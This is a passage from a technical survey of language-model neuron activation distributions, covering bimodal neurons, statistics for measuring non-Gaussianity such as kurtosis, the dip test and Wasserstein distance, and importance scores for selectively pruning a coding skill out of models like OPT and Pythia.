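A histogram with one peak can therefore contain two groups of inputs. If the means of two equal Gaussian groups are two standard deviations apart, the histogram has one peak, even though a cutoff at the midpoint puts 84% of tokens in the right group. The number of peaks also depends on the dataset. A neuron with separate values for German and English may look bimodal on a balanced mixture of the two and unimodal on ordinary web text.

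Two peaks show that a neuron's activations cluster around two values, but not which inputs belong to each cluster. Kurtosis is little help in finding such neurons because it depends on the clusters' relative sizes. For two Gaussian clusters four standard deviations apart, kurtosis is 1.7 if they are equal in size and 4.8 if one has 10% of the tokens, although both mixtures have two clear peaks.

### Where researchers have found them

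Pochinkov and Schoots published activation histograms for a bimodal attention neuron at position 240 in layer 2 of OPT-125M. The histograms cover three datasets: the Pile (a large collection of general text) without its GitHub portion, the Pile with GitHub, and code. If one peak corresponded to code, it should contain a larger share of the tokens on the code dataset than on the Pile without GitHub. But they didn't measure the peaks, and used the neuron only to illustrate that some distributions are hard to estimate.

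Pochinkov and colleagues show another bimodal attention neuron, from RoBERTa Large, a model trained to fill in missing words. Neither of its peaks is at zero. The two peaks may be partly due to how they collected the data. In the earlier pruning project, Pochinkov and Schoots recorded RoBERTa's activations at randomly chosen tokens, after replacing 80% of those tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token and leaving the rest unchanged. The later paper evaluates RoBERTa on the same kind of task. If it also recorded activations this way, a neuron that responds differently to masked and visible words would have two peaks. Separate histograms for masked and visible tokens would show whether this explains the peaks.

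Attention neurons with one peak away from zero have a simple possible explanation. Some models add a constant bias $b$ to each value vector, and because the attention weights sum to 1, averaging leaves it unchanged:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(v_j+b)=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j+b.$$

The bias shifts a neuron's distribution by the same amount on every token, so it carries no information about the text. OPT, Pythia and RoBERTa have these biases, while Galactica has none. Subtracting the bias before plotting would show how many off-zero peaks it accounts for. The bias can't produce a second peak, but it could explain why neither peak of the RoBERTa neuron is at zero.

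Levinson's pooled histograms of the residual stream had small peaks on both sides of the main one. Levinson located them with a peak-finding program tuned to avoid reporting false peaks, even if it missed some real ones. The number of peaks on the right stayed fairly constant from layer to layer, while the number on the left tended to fall in deeper layers. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the pooled distribution had two peaks and was almost perfectly symmetric.

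These results don't show that any single coordinate is bimodal. Pythia-160M has 768 residual stream coordinates, so one coordinate that stays close to an unusual value puts 0.13% of all values there, which could be enough to create a small side peak. The two peaks in the last layer could appear because half the coordinates have positive means and half have negative means. A histogram of the coordinates' means would test both explanations.

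The side peaks were clearer for Japanese text, especially in early layers. Levinson suggests that the models may process Japanese through separate channels. Tokenisation could be a simpler explanation. These models' tokenisers were built mostly from English text and split many Japanese characters into fragments, so a few tokens recur very often. In early layers the residual stream still depends heavily on the current token, so these frequent tokens could produce the clearer peaks.

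*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compares the pre-activations of feed-forward neurons in the second block of OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, and Pythia-1.4B, which uses GELU. It plots neurons whose distributions are unusually far from a Gaussian in Wasserstein distance. In the OPT example, the main peak is below zero and the positive tail has slight bumps. In the Pythia example, the main peak is near zero and several more pronounced peaks lie on the negative side. ReLU would set all of those negative values to zero, whereas GELU preserves some of the differences between them, and these differences matter for grammar.

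### How common they are

Pochinkov wrote in a 2023 post that a small number of attention neurons have several peaks. Pochinkov and Schoots later wrote that attention neurons often have either a heavy tail or a bimodal pattern, without separating the two, and Pochinkov and colleagues mention a minority that are not centred on zero. None of them gives a count. Kong and colleagues usually study the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance, but they chose that cutoff, and a strongly skewed neuron with one peak can also exceed it.

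*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* provides the closest thing to a count for newer models, covering Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. For each feed-forward neuron, the method builds one histogram per language from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and measures the area each pair of histograms shares. It then splits the seven languages into the two groups that overlap least. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found 2,972 neurons that set a single language apart, about 0.65% of the total. This number also depends on a cutoff, because the method keeps only the 1% of cases with the least overlap.

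Many of these neurons may not have two peaks. Their mean activation on their own language was about 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations from their mean on the others. A Gaussian group with one seventh of the tokens must be about 3.2 standard deviations from the rest to form its own peak. If the paper's figures refer to the spread within a language, a histogram of all seven languages would often show a single peak with a bulge on one side.

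The method also mainly uses the gate value after SiLU. After the gate value is multiplied by the "up" value, positive and negative values are about equally common, and the typical spread between the languages' means is only about a quarter as large. Peaks in the gate values could therefore merge before the output matrix.

The share of bimodal neurons in current models is unknown, but measuring it would take little compute. A 200-bin histogram of each neuron's activations and a test for more than one peak would be enough, provided the results held up on a second sample of text.

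### What could cause separate peaks

The most obvious cause of multiple peaks is that the neuron responds to context, such as the language of the text or whether it is code. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) identifies single neurons that mark a text's language in Pythia-70M and others that mark code in Pythia-1B. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a German neuron in Pythia-70M, neuron 669 in layer 3. They learned a cutoff to separate its activations on German from those on English, using 10,000 of each from European Parliament text. The cutoff's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97.

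If both groups were Gaussian with equal spread, that score would mean their centres were about 3.8 standard deviations apart. The neuron's activations would have two clear peaks on a balanced sample, but German would need to make up at least 3% of a mixed sample for its peak to be visible.

When Quirke and colleagues fixed this neuron at its average value on English text, the fully trained model's loss on German rose by over 10%. They also found 229 neurons that separated the two languages with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training, and ablating most of these had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language. A neuron can therefore have separate values for two contexts even if the model makes little use of the difference.

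The language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had a larger effect as a group. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* replaced the activations of each language's neurons with their means on the other languages. This raised the loss by an average of 1.20 on that language and 0.006 on the others. Shifting the same number of random neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by only 0.013, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the increase.

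In the same experiments, 93% of the neurons that the method linked to Chinese grouped Chinese with at least one other language, apart from the rest. This was most often Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. A researcher who compared only Chinese and English could easily mislabel these neurons as specific to Chinese.

Topics can also shift a neuron's values, but usually not far enough to create separate peaks. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded layer outputs in Llama-3.2-3B on labelled texts, including news stories on four topics. For the neurons that responded most strongly to a topic, the activation distributions for different topics had different centres and limited overlap. For the least responsive neurons, the distributions almost coincided. Activations within each topic looked roughly Gaussian. Average skewness was near zero, though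 positive and negative values can cancel, and average kurtosis across five datasets ranged from 3.2 to 4.0. Four roughly Gaussian groups with moderately different centres can easily combine into a single broad peak.

A neuron may instead respond to the type of the current token. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens that had similar input vectors but very different pre-activations in a given neuron. For neuron 5176 in the second block of Pythia-1.4B, these were mostly pairs of function words, such as "for" and "the". Other neurons in the same block separated "and", punctuation or numbers from other tokens. Token type is therefore a plausible cause of these neurons' peaks, but the pairs were chosen for their very different values, so they don't show what most of the tokens in each peak have in common. Labelling a random sample from each peak could show this. The order of tokens in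 a text also helps to separate the two causes. A context neuron should stay in the same peak for long runs of neighbouring tokens, while a token-type neuron should switch between peaks every few words.

A token's position in the text may also explain why some neurons have two peaks. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) measured how much a token's position reveals about whether a feed-forward neuron is on. The second layer of OPT-125M had ten neurons that switched on and off over particular ranges of positions, and together these ranges covered the whole text. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code. Larger OPT models encoded position less explicitly. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron was on, so some of these neurons may have a spike at zero and a smooth tail rather than two peaks.

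The bimodal attention neuron in OPT-125M is at a similar depth, so its activation would be worth plotting against position. Moving the same passage to different places in a longer text would test more directly whether the neuron responds to position. OPT adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. Many newer models encode position only inside the attention computation, so neurons that respond to position are probably rarer in them, except for those that respond to the first token.

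In attention neurons, the attention weights may cause the multiple peaks. When a head attends to a sink, usually the first token, each of its neurons takes a nearly constant value, which produces a narrow peak. If that value is far from zero, the tokens on which the head attends elsewhere produce a second, wider peak.

The inputs don't even have to fall into two kinds. Suppose that a head divides its attention between two tokens whose value vectors have the coordinates $v_1$ and $v_2$. The neuron's activation is then

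$$v_2+(v_1-v_2)A,\qquad A=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two attention scores. Let $u$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting the derivative of the density of $A$ to zero gives

$$\tanh(u/2)=u/\sigma^2,$$

which has solutions other than $u=0$ only if $\sigma^2>2$. Above that limit, the activation has two peaks even though the score difference has just one. At $\sigma=2$, the peaks are at $A\approx0.02$ and $A\approx0.98$, although about 73% of the time the head still gives each of the two tokens at least a tenth of its attention. Real value vectors vary from text to text, which would blur the peaks.

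One could test for this cause by recording the attention weights along with each activation. If attention to the first token is responsible, the narrow peak should contain the tokens whose attention weight on the first token is close to 1, and removing those tokens should remove the peak. If the head instead switches between two tokens, the difference between their attention scores should have a single peak even though the activation has two.

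## Measuring how far a distribution is from a Gaussian

Several scores measure how far a neuron's activation distribution is from a Gaussian, and they often identify different neurons as unusual. None depends on the neuron's mean or overall scale. In the formulas below, $z_t=(x_t-\mu)/s$ is the standardised activation on token $t$.

### Skewness and kurtosis

Skewness, the average of $z_t^3$, cannot detect symmetric departures from a Gaussian, such as two equal peaks. Kurtosis, the average of $z_t^4$, mainly reflects the tails. Westfall (2014) argues in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P* that it reveals almost nothing about the shape of the peak.

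Kurtosis has no upper limit, but it can't fall below 1, the value for a neuron that takes only two values, each equally often. The kurtosis of a neuron with two peaks can therefore be at most 2 below the Gaussian value of 3, while that of a neuron with long tails can be hundreds above it. If we rank neurons by how far their kurtosis is from 3, almost all the neurons at the top will have long tails.

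The two statistics together give a cheap test for two peaks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, kurtosis is always at least the squared skewness plus 1, with equality only for distributions that take exactly two values. The ratio

$$\frac{\text{skewness}^2+1}{\text{kurtosis}},$$

called the bimodality coefficient, is therefore 1 for a two-valued neuron. It is 0.33 for a Gaussian and 0.17 for a double exponential. A common rule treats anything above 0.56, the value for a uniform distribution, as a sign of two peaks. The rule is unreliable for neurons, because a standard Gaussian that has passed through a ReLU scores 0.68 with only one peak.

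In language models, high kurtosis seems to go with short, recurring patterns in the text. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) searched the residual streams of three models for strongly non-Gaussian directions and measured how much of the preceding text each direction needed to respond. Directions with higher kurtosis tended to need less text (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). One direction in GPT-2 Small, with an excess kurtosis of 298, responded to the word "after" and needed only that word. Another, with an excess kurtosis of 31, responded to video game language and needed about three tokens on average. A search by kurtosis would therefore probably favour neurons that detect particular words over neurons that track the language or topic of a text.

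### Entropy

Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, $H=-\int p(x)\ln p(x)\,dx$. The shortfall is called negentropy:

$$J=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e s^2)-H.$$

Negentropy is zero only for a Gaussian, so in principle it detects any departure from one. The three-valued neuron from the first section, with activations of −1.73, 0 and +1.73 at probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, has the same skewness and kurtosis as a Gaussian but infinite negentropy.

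But negentropy is infinite for any neuron that takes one exact value on a nonzero share of tokens, which includes every ReLU neuron that is sometimes off. A histogram gives a finite estimate, but it depends on the bin width. For the neuron that is always at +1 or −1, the estimate is 3.0 with bins 0.1 wide and 5.3 with bins 0.01 wide. Two narrow peaks also have the same entropy whether they are close together or far apart, so the distance between them affects negentropy only through the variance.

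Independent component analysis, which Liu and Han use to find non-Gaussian directions, uses the average of $\ln\cosh z$ as a rough substitute for negentropy that doesn't require a histogram. This average is 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.338 for a double exponential, 0.357 for the three-valued neuron and 0.434 for the two-valued one. Because $\ln\cosh z$ grows only linearly for large $|z|$, outliers affect its average far less than they affect kurtosis. Like any single average, however, it can happen to match the Gaussian value when the distribution isn't Gaussian.

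### Wasserstein distance

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, considered entropy and other measures for finding neurons with irregular distributions, and settled on the Wasserstein distance. They standardise a neuron's outputs and compute

$$W_1=\int_0^1\left|F^{-1}(q)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\right|dq,$$

where $F^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the standardised outputs fall, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the same for a standard Gaussian. In practice, this amounts to sorting the outputs, pairing each one with the Gaussian value of the same rank, and averaging the gaps.

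For the two-valued neuron, the lower half of the Gaussian is paired with −1 and the upper half with +1, so that

$$W_1=2\int_0^\infty |u-1|\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,du\approx0.54.$$

For the three-valued neuron, the lowest sixth of the Gaussian (everything below −0.97) maps to −1.73, the highest sixth to +1.73, and the rest to 0. The distance is 0.44, compared with 0.15 for the double exponential.

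Standardising by the standard deviation makes the measure sensitive to outliers. In the earlier example, replacing one of 1,000 roughly Gaussian values with 300 raises the standard deviation to 9.5, and dividing by it squeezes the other 999 values into a narrow spike. The distance is then about 0.74, higher than for the two-valued neuron.

### Counting peaks

Counting peaks in a raw histogram is unreliable. Suppose a neuron's activations are exactly Gaussian and the bins are 0.05 standard deviations wide. With 100,000 tokens, each of the tallest bins holds about 2,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 45. The expected difference between the middle bin and its neighbour is only two or three tokens, so the histogram will usually show several false peaks near the top.

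The usual remedy is to replace each activation by a small Gaussian of width $h$, called the bandwidth, and add them up:

$$\hat f_h(x)=\frac{1}{Nh\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_t e^{-(x-x_t)^2/2h^2}.$$

A larger $h$ removes false peaks but can also merge real ones. Silverman's critical bandwidth is the smallest $h$ at which the curve has a single peak. For two equal Gaussian groups with standard deviation $s$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, smoothing increases each group's standard deviation to $\sqrt{s^2+h^2}$. By the two-standard-deviation rule from the previous section, the peaks merge at $h=\sqrt{d^2/4-s^2}$. The p-value is the fraction of many samples drawn from the smoothed single-peak curve whose critical bandwidths are at least as large as the observed one.

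Zhang and Wang (2026), in *critband*, tested their program on twelve mixtures of Gaussians, with ten random samples of each. The critical bandwidth varied between samples by less than 5% for nine mixtures and by about 25% for the three borderline ones. They also report that a standard R function found 772 peaks in a sample of 500 values from two clearly separate groups, and they attribute this to a default bandwidth that smooths too little. That explanation is doubtful, because the default is about 0.12 for this mixture and their own program found two peaks with a bandwidth rule that gives 0.14. The smoothed curve is a sum of 500 Gaussians of equal width, which can't have more than 500 peaks, so many of the 772 must be numerical errors, probably where the curve is almost zero. Requiring a minimum height for each peak would remove them.

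Automatic bandwidths can fail on neurons for another reason. Zhang and Wang's rule is

$$h=1.06\,\min\left(s,\frac{\text{interquartile range}}{1.34}\right)N^{-1/5}.$$

If a ReLU neuron is off on more than three quarters of tokens, its interquartile range is zero, and so is the bandwidth.

Hartigan's dip test needs no bandwidth. It compares the cumulative distribution of the sample, $F_N$, with the closest distribution that has a single peak:

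$$D=\min_{G\ \text{unimodal}}\ \max_x\,|F_N(x)-G(x)|.$$

The dip is close to zero for large samples from any single-peaked distribution, however skewed or long-tailed, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for the two-valued neuron. It can't detect groups that overlap enough to form one peak. Rare groups are also hard to detect, because adding a cluster containing a fraction $p$ of the tokens to a single-peaked distribution can't raise the dip above $p/2$.

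### Counting Gaussians

Another approach is to fit mixtures of one, two, three or more Gaussians and choose a number with the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln N-2\ln L,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture and $k$ is the number of fitted quantities. The mixture with the lowest BIC wins. Each additional Gaussian adds a mean, a width and a weight, so it must improve the fit enough to pay a penalty of $3\ln N$.

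BIC selects the number of groups, which may be larger than the number of peaks. In one of Zhang and Wang's cases, the centres of two equal groups were 2.5 standard deviations apart, which produces a shallow dip. With 600 values, BIC correctly selected two Gaussians, while Silverman's test found no significant evidence of a second peak (p = 0.25). BIC does better here because the groups are Gaussian. A double exponential has one peak and no separate groups, but BIC would still select several Gaussians with similar centres and different widths to fit it.

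Large samples make this worse. With 100,000 tokens, a second Gaussian has to raise the log-likelihood by only 17 in total, or 0.00017 per token, to be accepted. When the data are double-exponential, the log-likelihood of a single fitted Gaussian is 0.072 per token below that of the true density, a gap more than 400 times as large. Almost any smooth departure from a Gaussian is therefore enough to add a component.

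Sawmya and colleagues tested whether the number of Gaussians fitted to a neuron's outputs, up to 16, could predict how much the neuron would gain from pruning its weights separately for different kinds of input. In one feed-forward layer of Pythia-1.4B, the number of Gaussians explained almost none of the variation in that gain ($R^2\le0.001$). The Wasserstein distance was the best predictor of the four measures they compared, which also included the outputs' average magnitude and variance.

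### Seven shapes compared

The table gives exact values for seven distributions, without sampling error. The Gaussian groups in the fourth row are equal in size, and their centres are four within-group standard deviations apart. In the fifth row, 1% of tokens form a Gaussian group ten within-group standard deviations from the rest, as they might for a neuron that detects a rare feature.

| | Skewness | Kurtosis | Negentropy | Dip | Wasserstein distance |
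|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double-exponential | 0 | 6 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Standard Gaussian after ReLU | 1.6 | 5.4 | infinite | 0 | 0.42 |
| Two Gaussian groups | 0 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.046 | 0.20 |
| Rare group of 1% | 3.5 | 27 | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
| Three values | 0 | 3 | infinite | 0.083 | 0.44 |
| Two values | 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Kurtosis is highest for the rare group and the double exponential, while the Wasserstein distance is highest for the two neurons whose activations sit at a few separate values. The rankings differ because the two measures weight tokens differently. The Wasserstein distance averages over all tokens, and most activations of a double-exponential neuron are close to where a Gaussian would put them, so the few extreme values don't raise the average much.

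Roughly speaking, kurtosis detects tails, while the Wasserstein distance detects separated peaks but can also be high for a distribution with one peak. A Gaussian after ReLU has a single peak and scores 0.42, twice as much as two well-separated Gaussian groups. A high Wasserstein distance shows that much of the distribution is out of place compared with a Gaussian, but checking for more than one peak still requires the dip or a histogram. In the Llama-2-7B example from Sawmya and colleagues, an irregular neuron scored 0.524 and a randomly chosen one 0.050, but these scores alone don't show whether either neuron has several peaks.

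### Rankings in Llama 3.1 8B

Kong and colleagues compared these rankings in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of its 32 layers, they used the gate inputs before SiLU to select the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance, by absolute skewness and by absolute excess kurtosis. They measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so each list has 143, and two random lists would share one or two.

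| Compared with the top 1% by Wasserstein distance | Jaccard index across layers | Shared neurons, out of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by kurtosis | 0.08 to 0.28 | 22 to 63 |
| Top 1% by skewness | 0.24 to 0.53 | 56 to 99 |

The lists of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance and the highest absolute excess kurtosis overlap far more than chance would predict, but in every layer most of the neurons on one list are missing from the other. This is partly because a neuron with two equal peaks has an absolute excess kurtosis of at most 2, which is too low to make the kurtosis list alongside long-tailed neurons. The low overlap also suggests that outliers aren't the main reason for high Wasserstein distances in this model, since a neuron with a few huge outliers would rank near the top of both lists.

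The larger overlap with skewness suggests that many of the selected neurons have lopsided activation distributions. Kong and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it agreed best with mapping difficulty, a measure of how strongly a neuron separates similar inputs.

### Special directions and random projections

Elhage and colleagues tested whether the coordinates of the residual stream are special directions (a "privileged basis") by looking for heavy tails across the coordinates of each token's vector. They measured this with kurtosis, computed across coordinates and averaged over many tokens.

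If the coordinates aren't special, each feature of the text should correspond to a random direction. Drawing each coordinate independently from a Gaussian and rescaling the vector gives a random direction, so the coordinates of a long random vector look like a Gaussian sample. The same is true of a sum of such vectors, so the kurtosis should be about 3. A clearly higher value is evidence that the coordinates are special, but a value of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because features that line up with the coordinates could happen to have Gaussian values.

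Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes of the high kurtosis in their 200-million-parameter model, so they considered Adam, the usual training algorithm, the most likely remaining cause. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so it treats the coordinates differently from other directions. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred directions. Excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

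This test doesn't measure the shape of any single neuron's activation distribution. If all the neurons in an attention head are Gaussian on each token, with a shared variance that changes from token to token, the kurtosis across the head's coordinates is about 3. Every neuron can still be double-exponential over the whole dataset, and rotating the coordinates changes neither result. Conversely, as with pooled histograms, differences in scale between Gaussian neurons can raise the kurtosis across coordinates.

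Random directions usually look more Gaussian than the coordinates themselves. If $x_1,\dots,x_d$ are independent with equal variance and excess kurtosis $\gamma$, and the weights $w_i$ have squares that sum to 1, then

$$\text{excess kurtosis of }\sum_i w_ix_i=\gamma\sum_i w_i^4.$$

For a random direction, $\sum_i w_i^4$ averages $3/(d+2)$, so in a stream with 768 dimensions, an excess kurtosis of 100 in every coordinate would shrink to about 0.4 on average along such a direction. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) derive a similar reduction for layers that mix all their inputs in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*. In a normal transformer, the residual connection also carries each coordinate forward unmixed, which preserves much of its kurtosis. When they trained transformers without residual connections, using suitable initial weights and training algorithms, the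 activations stayed close to Gaussian.

Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis along 32,768 random directions in each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million tokens. Activations along most of these directions were nearly Gaussian. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into features that are rarely active, had higher kurtosis. Directions from independent component analysis had the highest, as expected, because that method searches for non-Gaussian directions. However, Liu and Han first rescaled every token's vector to length 1, which removes differences in scale between tokens that could otherwise give even random directions long tails.

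### Sample size, precision and dataset

Some of these measures need far more tokens than others. With 1,000 independent tokens, the measured kurtosis of a double-exponential neuron has a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily come out at 5 or 7 instead of 6. With 100,000 tokens, the error falls to 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is never exactly zero in a finite sample, even for a truly Gaussian neuron. Such a neuron would score up to about 0.04 on average with 1,000 tokens and about 0.004 with 100,000. The score with 1,000 tokens is not far below the 0.050 of Sawmya and colleagues' random neuron.

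The dip test becomes too sensitive as samples grow. The dip needed for significance at the 5% level falls as $1/\sqrt N$, from about 0.0015 at 100,000 tokens to 0.00005 at the 100 million that Gurnee and colleagues used. With that many tokens, tiny irregularities are enough to reject the hypothesis of a single peak. Rounding alone could cause a rejection, because the common bfloat16 number format has only 128 possible values between 1 and 2, so many activations are rounded to the same value.

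Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, propose standardizing the dip by subtracting its average for uniform samples of the same size and dividing by its standard deviation for those samples. This gives a single threshold for all sample sizes, but their analysis shows that the score of a multimodal distribution still grows as $\sqrt N$. They recommend testing smaller subsamples when the sample is very large. If every neuron has the same number of tokens, as is usual, the raw dip ranks the neurons in the same order and is easier to interpret.

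In small samples, the dip test can miss a second peak because it compares the data with a uniform distribution, which is so flat that chance easily produces a large dip. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a biology paper, instead draws the comparison samples from a single-peaked curve fitted to the data, and detects two peaks with fewer observations.

All of these thresholds assume independent values, but the values at neighbouring tokens aren't independent. For a neuron that responds to the language of the text, 100,000 tokens from 100 texts provide only about 100 independent observations. Resampling whole texts rather than single tokens would give more accurate error estimates.

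The choice of text can matter even more than the amount. Sawmya and colleagues, and Kong and colleagues, both computed Wasserstein distances on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where a neuron that responds only to code might look perfectly Gaussian. The proportions of a mixed dataset matter as well. If a neuron has one Gaussian group of activations for code and another for prose, with equal spread $s$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, its excess kurtosis is

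$$\frac{p(1-p)\,[1-6p(1-p)]\,d^4}{[s^2+p(1-p)d^2]^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of code. This is negative when code and prose are equally common, positive when code is rare, and zero when code makes up 21% of the tokens, no matter how far apart the two groups are.

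## Importance scores for pruning a skill out of a model

Machine unlearning aims to remove particular data or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Pochinkov and Schoots do this by deleting neurons, a method they call selective pruning. They compute one score for each neuron on each of two datasets, without using histograms, then decide whether to delete the neuron based on the ratio of the two scores.

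### Selective pruning step by step

The method needs a forget dataset, which shows the skill to remove, and a retain dataset, which shows the skills to keep. In the main experiments, these were computer code and general text with most of the code filtered out. Pochinkov and Schoots run the model on 100,000 tokens of each, taken from texts of at most 1,000 tokens, and compute an importance $I$ for every neuron $n$. The neuron's score is

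$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, which is about 3,900 of the 196,608 feed-forward neurons in OPT-1.3B. Then they run the pruned model on both datasets, recompute the scores and delete another 2%. After 50 rounds no neurons are left. They measure accuracy after every round, so in practice one would stop as soon as the skill was weak enough or the damage elsewhere too large.

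Importance scores are recomputed between pruning steps because another part of the model may take over the function of a deleted one. On OPT-1.3B, deleting the same number of neurons in a single step did slightly better than recomputing in the early stages, by an amount close to the statistical error. Later, single-step pruning became erratic, and accuracy on code sometimes rose as more neurons were deleted.

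They tried four importance functions. Three are statistics from the first section: the mean absolute value ($I_{\text{abs}}$), the root mean square ($I_{\text{rms}}$) and the standard deviation ($I_{\text{std}}$). The fourth is the frequency ($I_{\text{freq}}$), the share of tokens on which the activation is positive.

These scores are based on the premise that zero is a neuron's default value and carries no information, while other values provide information when it is relevant. The activations of feed-forward neurons have a large spike at zero, as do those of most attention neurons. The standard deviation is instead used because a neuron with more varied activations can carry more information. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't use the frequency score for attention neurons, where positive values have no special meaning.

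### What the scores measure

Two of the scores make sense even without the premise. Deleting a neuron with activation $x$ and output weights $w$ changes the block's output by $xw$. The average length of this change is $I_{\text{abs}}\lVert w\rVert$, and its mean square is $I_{\text{rms}}^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, whatever the distribution of $x$. Since $\lVert w\rVert$ cancels in the ratio, each score measures how much further the deletion moves the residual stream on forget text than on retain text.

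If a constant $c$ replaces the neuron instead, the mean squared change is

$$\left[(\mu-c)^2+s^2\right]\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's mean and $s$ is its standard deviation. At $c=\mu$ only $s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ remains. The standard deviation therefore suits neurons that one replaces with their mean, and the root mean square suits neurons that one deletes.

A neuron that stays at 5 on every token carries no information, but deleting it still shifts the residual stream by $5\lVert w\rVert$ on every token, where $w$ is the neuron's output weight vector. Deletion is harmless on retain text only if the neuron is usually near zero there. The size of the shift is also an imperfect guide to damage, because two shifts of equal size can have very different effects on the model's predictions.

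A ratio can also rank neurons with almost no effect near the top, because multiplying a neuron's activations by a constant doesn't change its score (ignoring $\epsilon$). This property is convenient when comparing layers, since the scale of activations varies between them. But a ReLU neuron that is active on 20 of 100,000 forget tokens and 2 of 100,000 retain tokens, at similar values, has a score of about 10 under mean absolute value.

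### Three neurons that cause trouble

Three made-up attention neurons illustrate how the scores behave when the premise fails or when rare values matter. The skill to forget is coding, and each neuron responds differently to code than to general text.

- **Two values.** The activation is always +1 or −1. The split is 50/50 on general text, but on code 90% of activations are +1.
- **Centred at 5.** The activations are Gaussian with mean 5. Their standard deviation is 0.1 on general text and 0.3 on code.
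- **Rare jumps.** The activations follow a double exponential with scale $b=0.1$, except that they jump to 10 on 0.1% of code tokens.

The table gives each neuron's score, so 1.0 means that the importance is the same on both datasets.

| | Frequency | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Centred at 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
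| Rare jumps | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The two-valued neuron distinguishes code from general text fairly well. On an equal mixture, guessing "code" whenever it is at +1 and "general text" otherwise would be right 70% of the time. But its mean absolute value and root mean square are exactly 1 on both datasets. Its standard deviation falls from 1 on general text to 0.6 on code, so the standard deviation score would rank it among the neurons to keep. Only the frequency score is high, and Pochinkov and Schoots did not use that score for attention neurons.

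The frequency score works here only because the two values lie on opposite sides of zero. If they were 1 and 3, the frequency would be 100% on both datasets. The mean absolute value score would be 1.4 if 90% of code tokens were at 3 and 0.6 if 90% were at 1, even though the neuron would be equally informative in both cases.

For attention neurons, a constant shift in activations can be completely arbitrary, because moving a constant bias from the value vectors to the block's output bias leaves the model computing exactly the same function. The move changes the neurons' mean absolute values and root mean squares, but not their standard deviations.

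The neuron centred at 5 has a mean absolute value of 5 on both datasets, and its root mean square rises by less than 0.2%. These low scores are reasonable for deletion, because removing the neuron would disturb the model almost exactly as much on general text as on code. The neuron would be a much better candidate for replacement with a constant near 5.

For the neuron with rare jumps, the mean absolute value rises by 10% and the root mean square by 145%. The mean of the square root of the absolute value, which Pochinkov also tried in 2023, would rise by only 1%. Whether this neuron should get a high score depends on what the jumps do. They could be essential for some rare piece of syntax or have no effect on the prediction.

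### Results for code and general text

In the 2023 project, Pochinkov found that the mean absolute value and the mean square root worked about equally well for attention neurons, and both worked much better than the standard deviation. This is expected from the argument above, because Pochinkov deleted the neurons rather than replacing them with their means.

The 2024 paper compared the scores on more models. It summarised each run by the largest gap across the 50 steps between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. Accuracy is how often the model's top prediction for the next token is correct. The table shows Pochinkov and Schoots's results for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

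| Neurons deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

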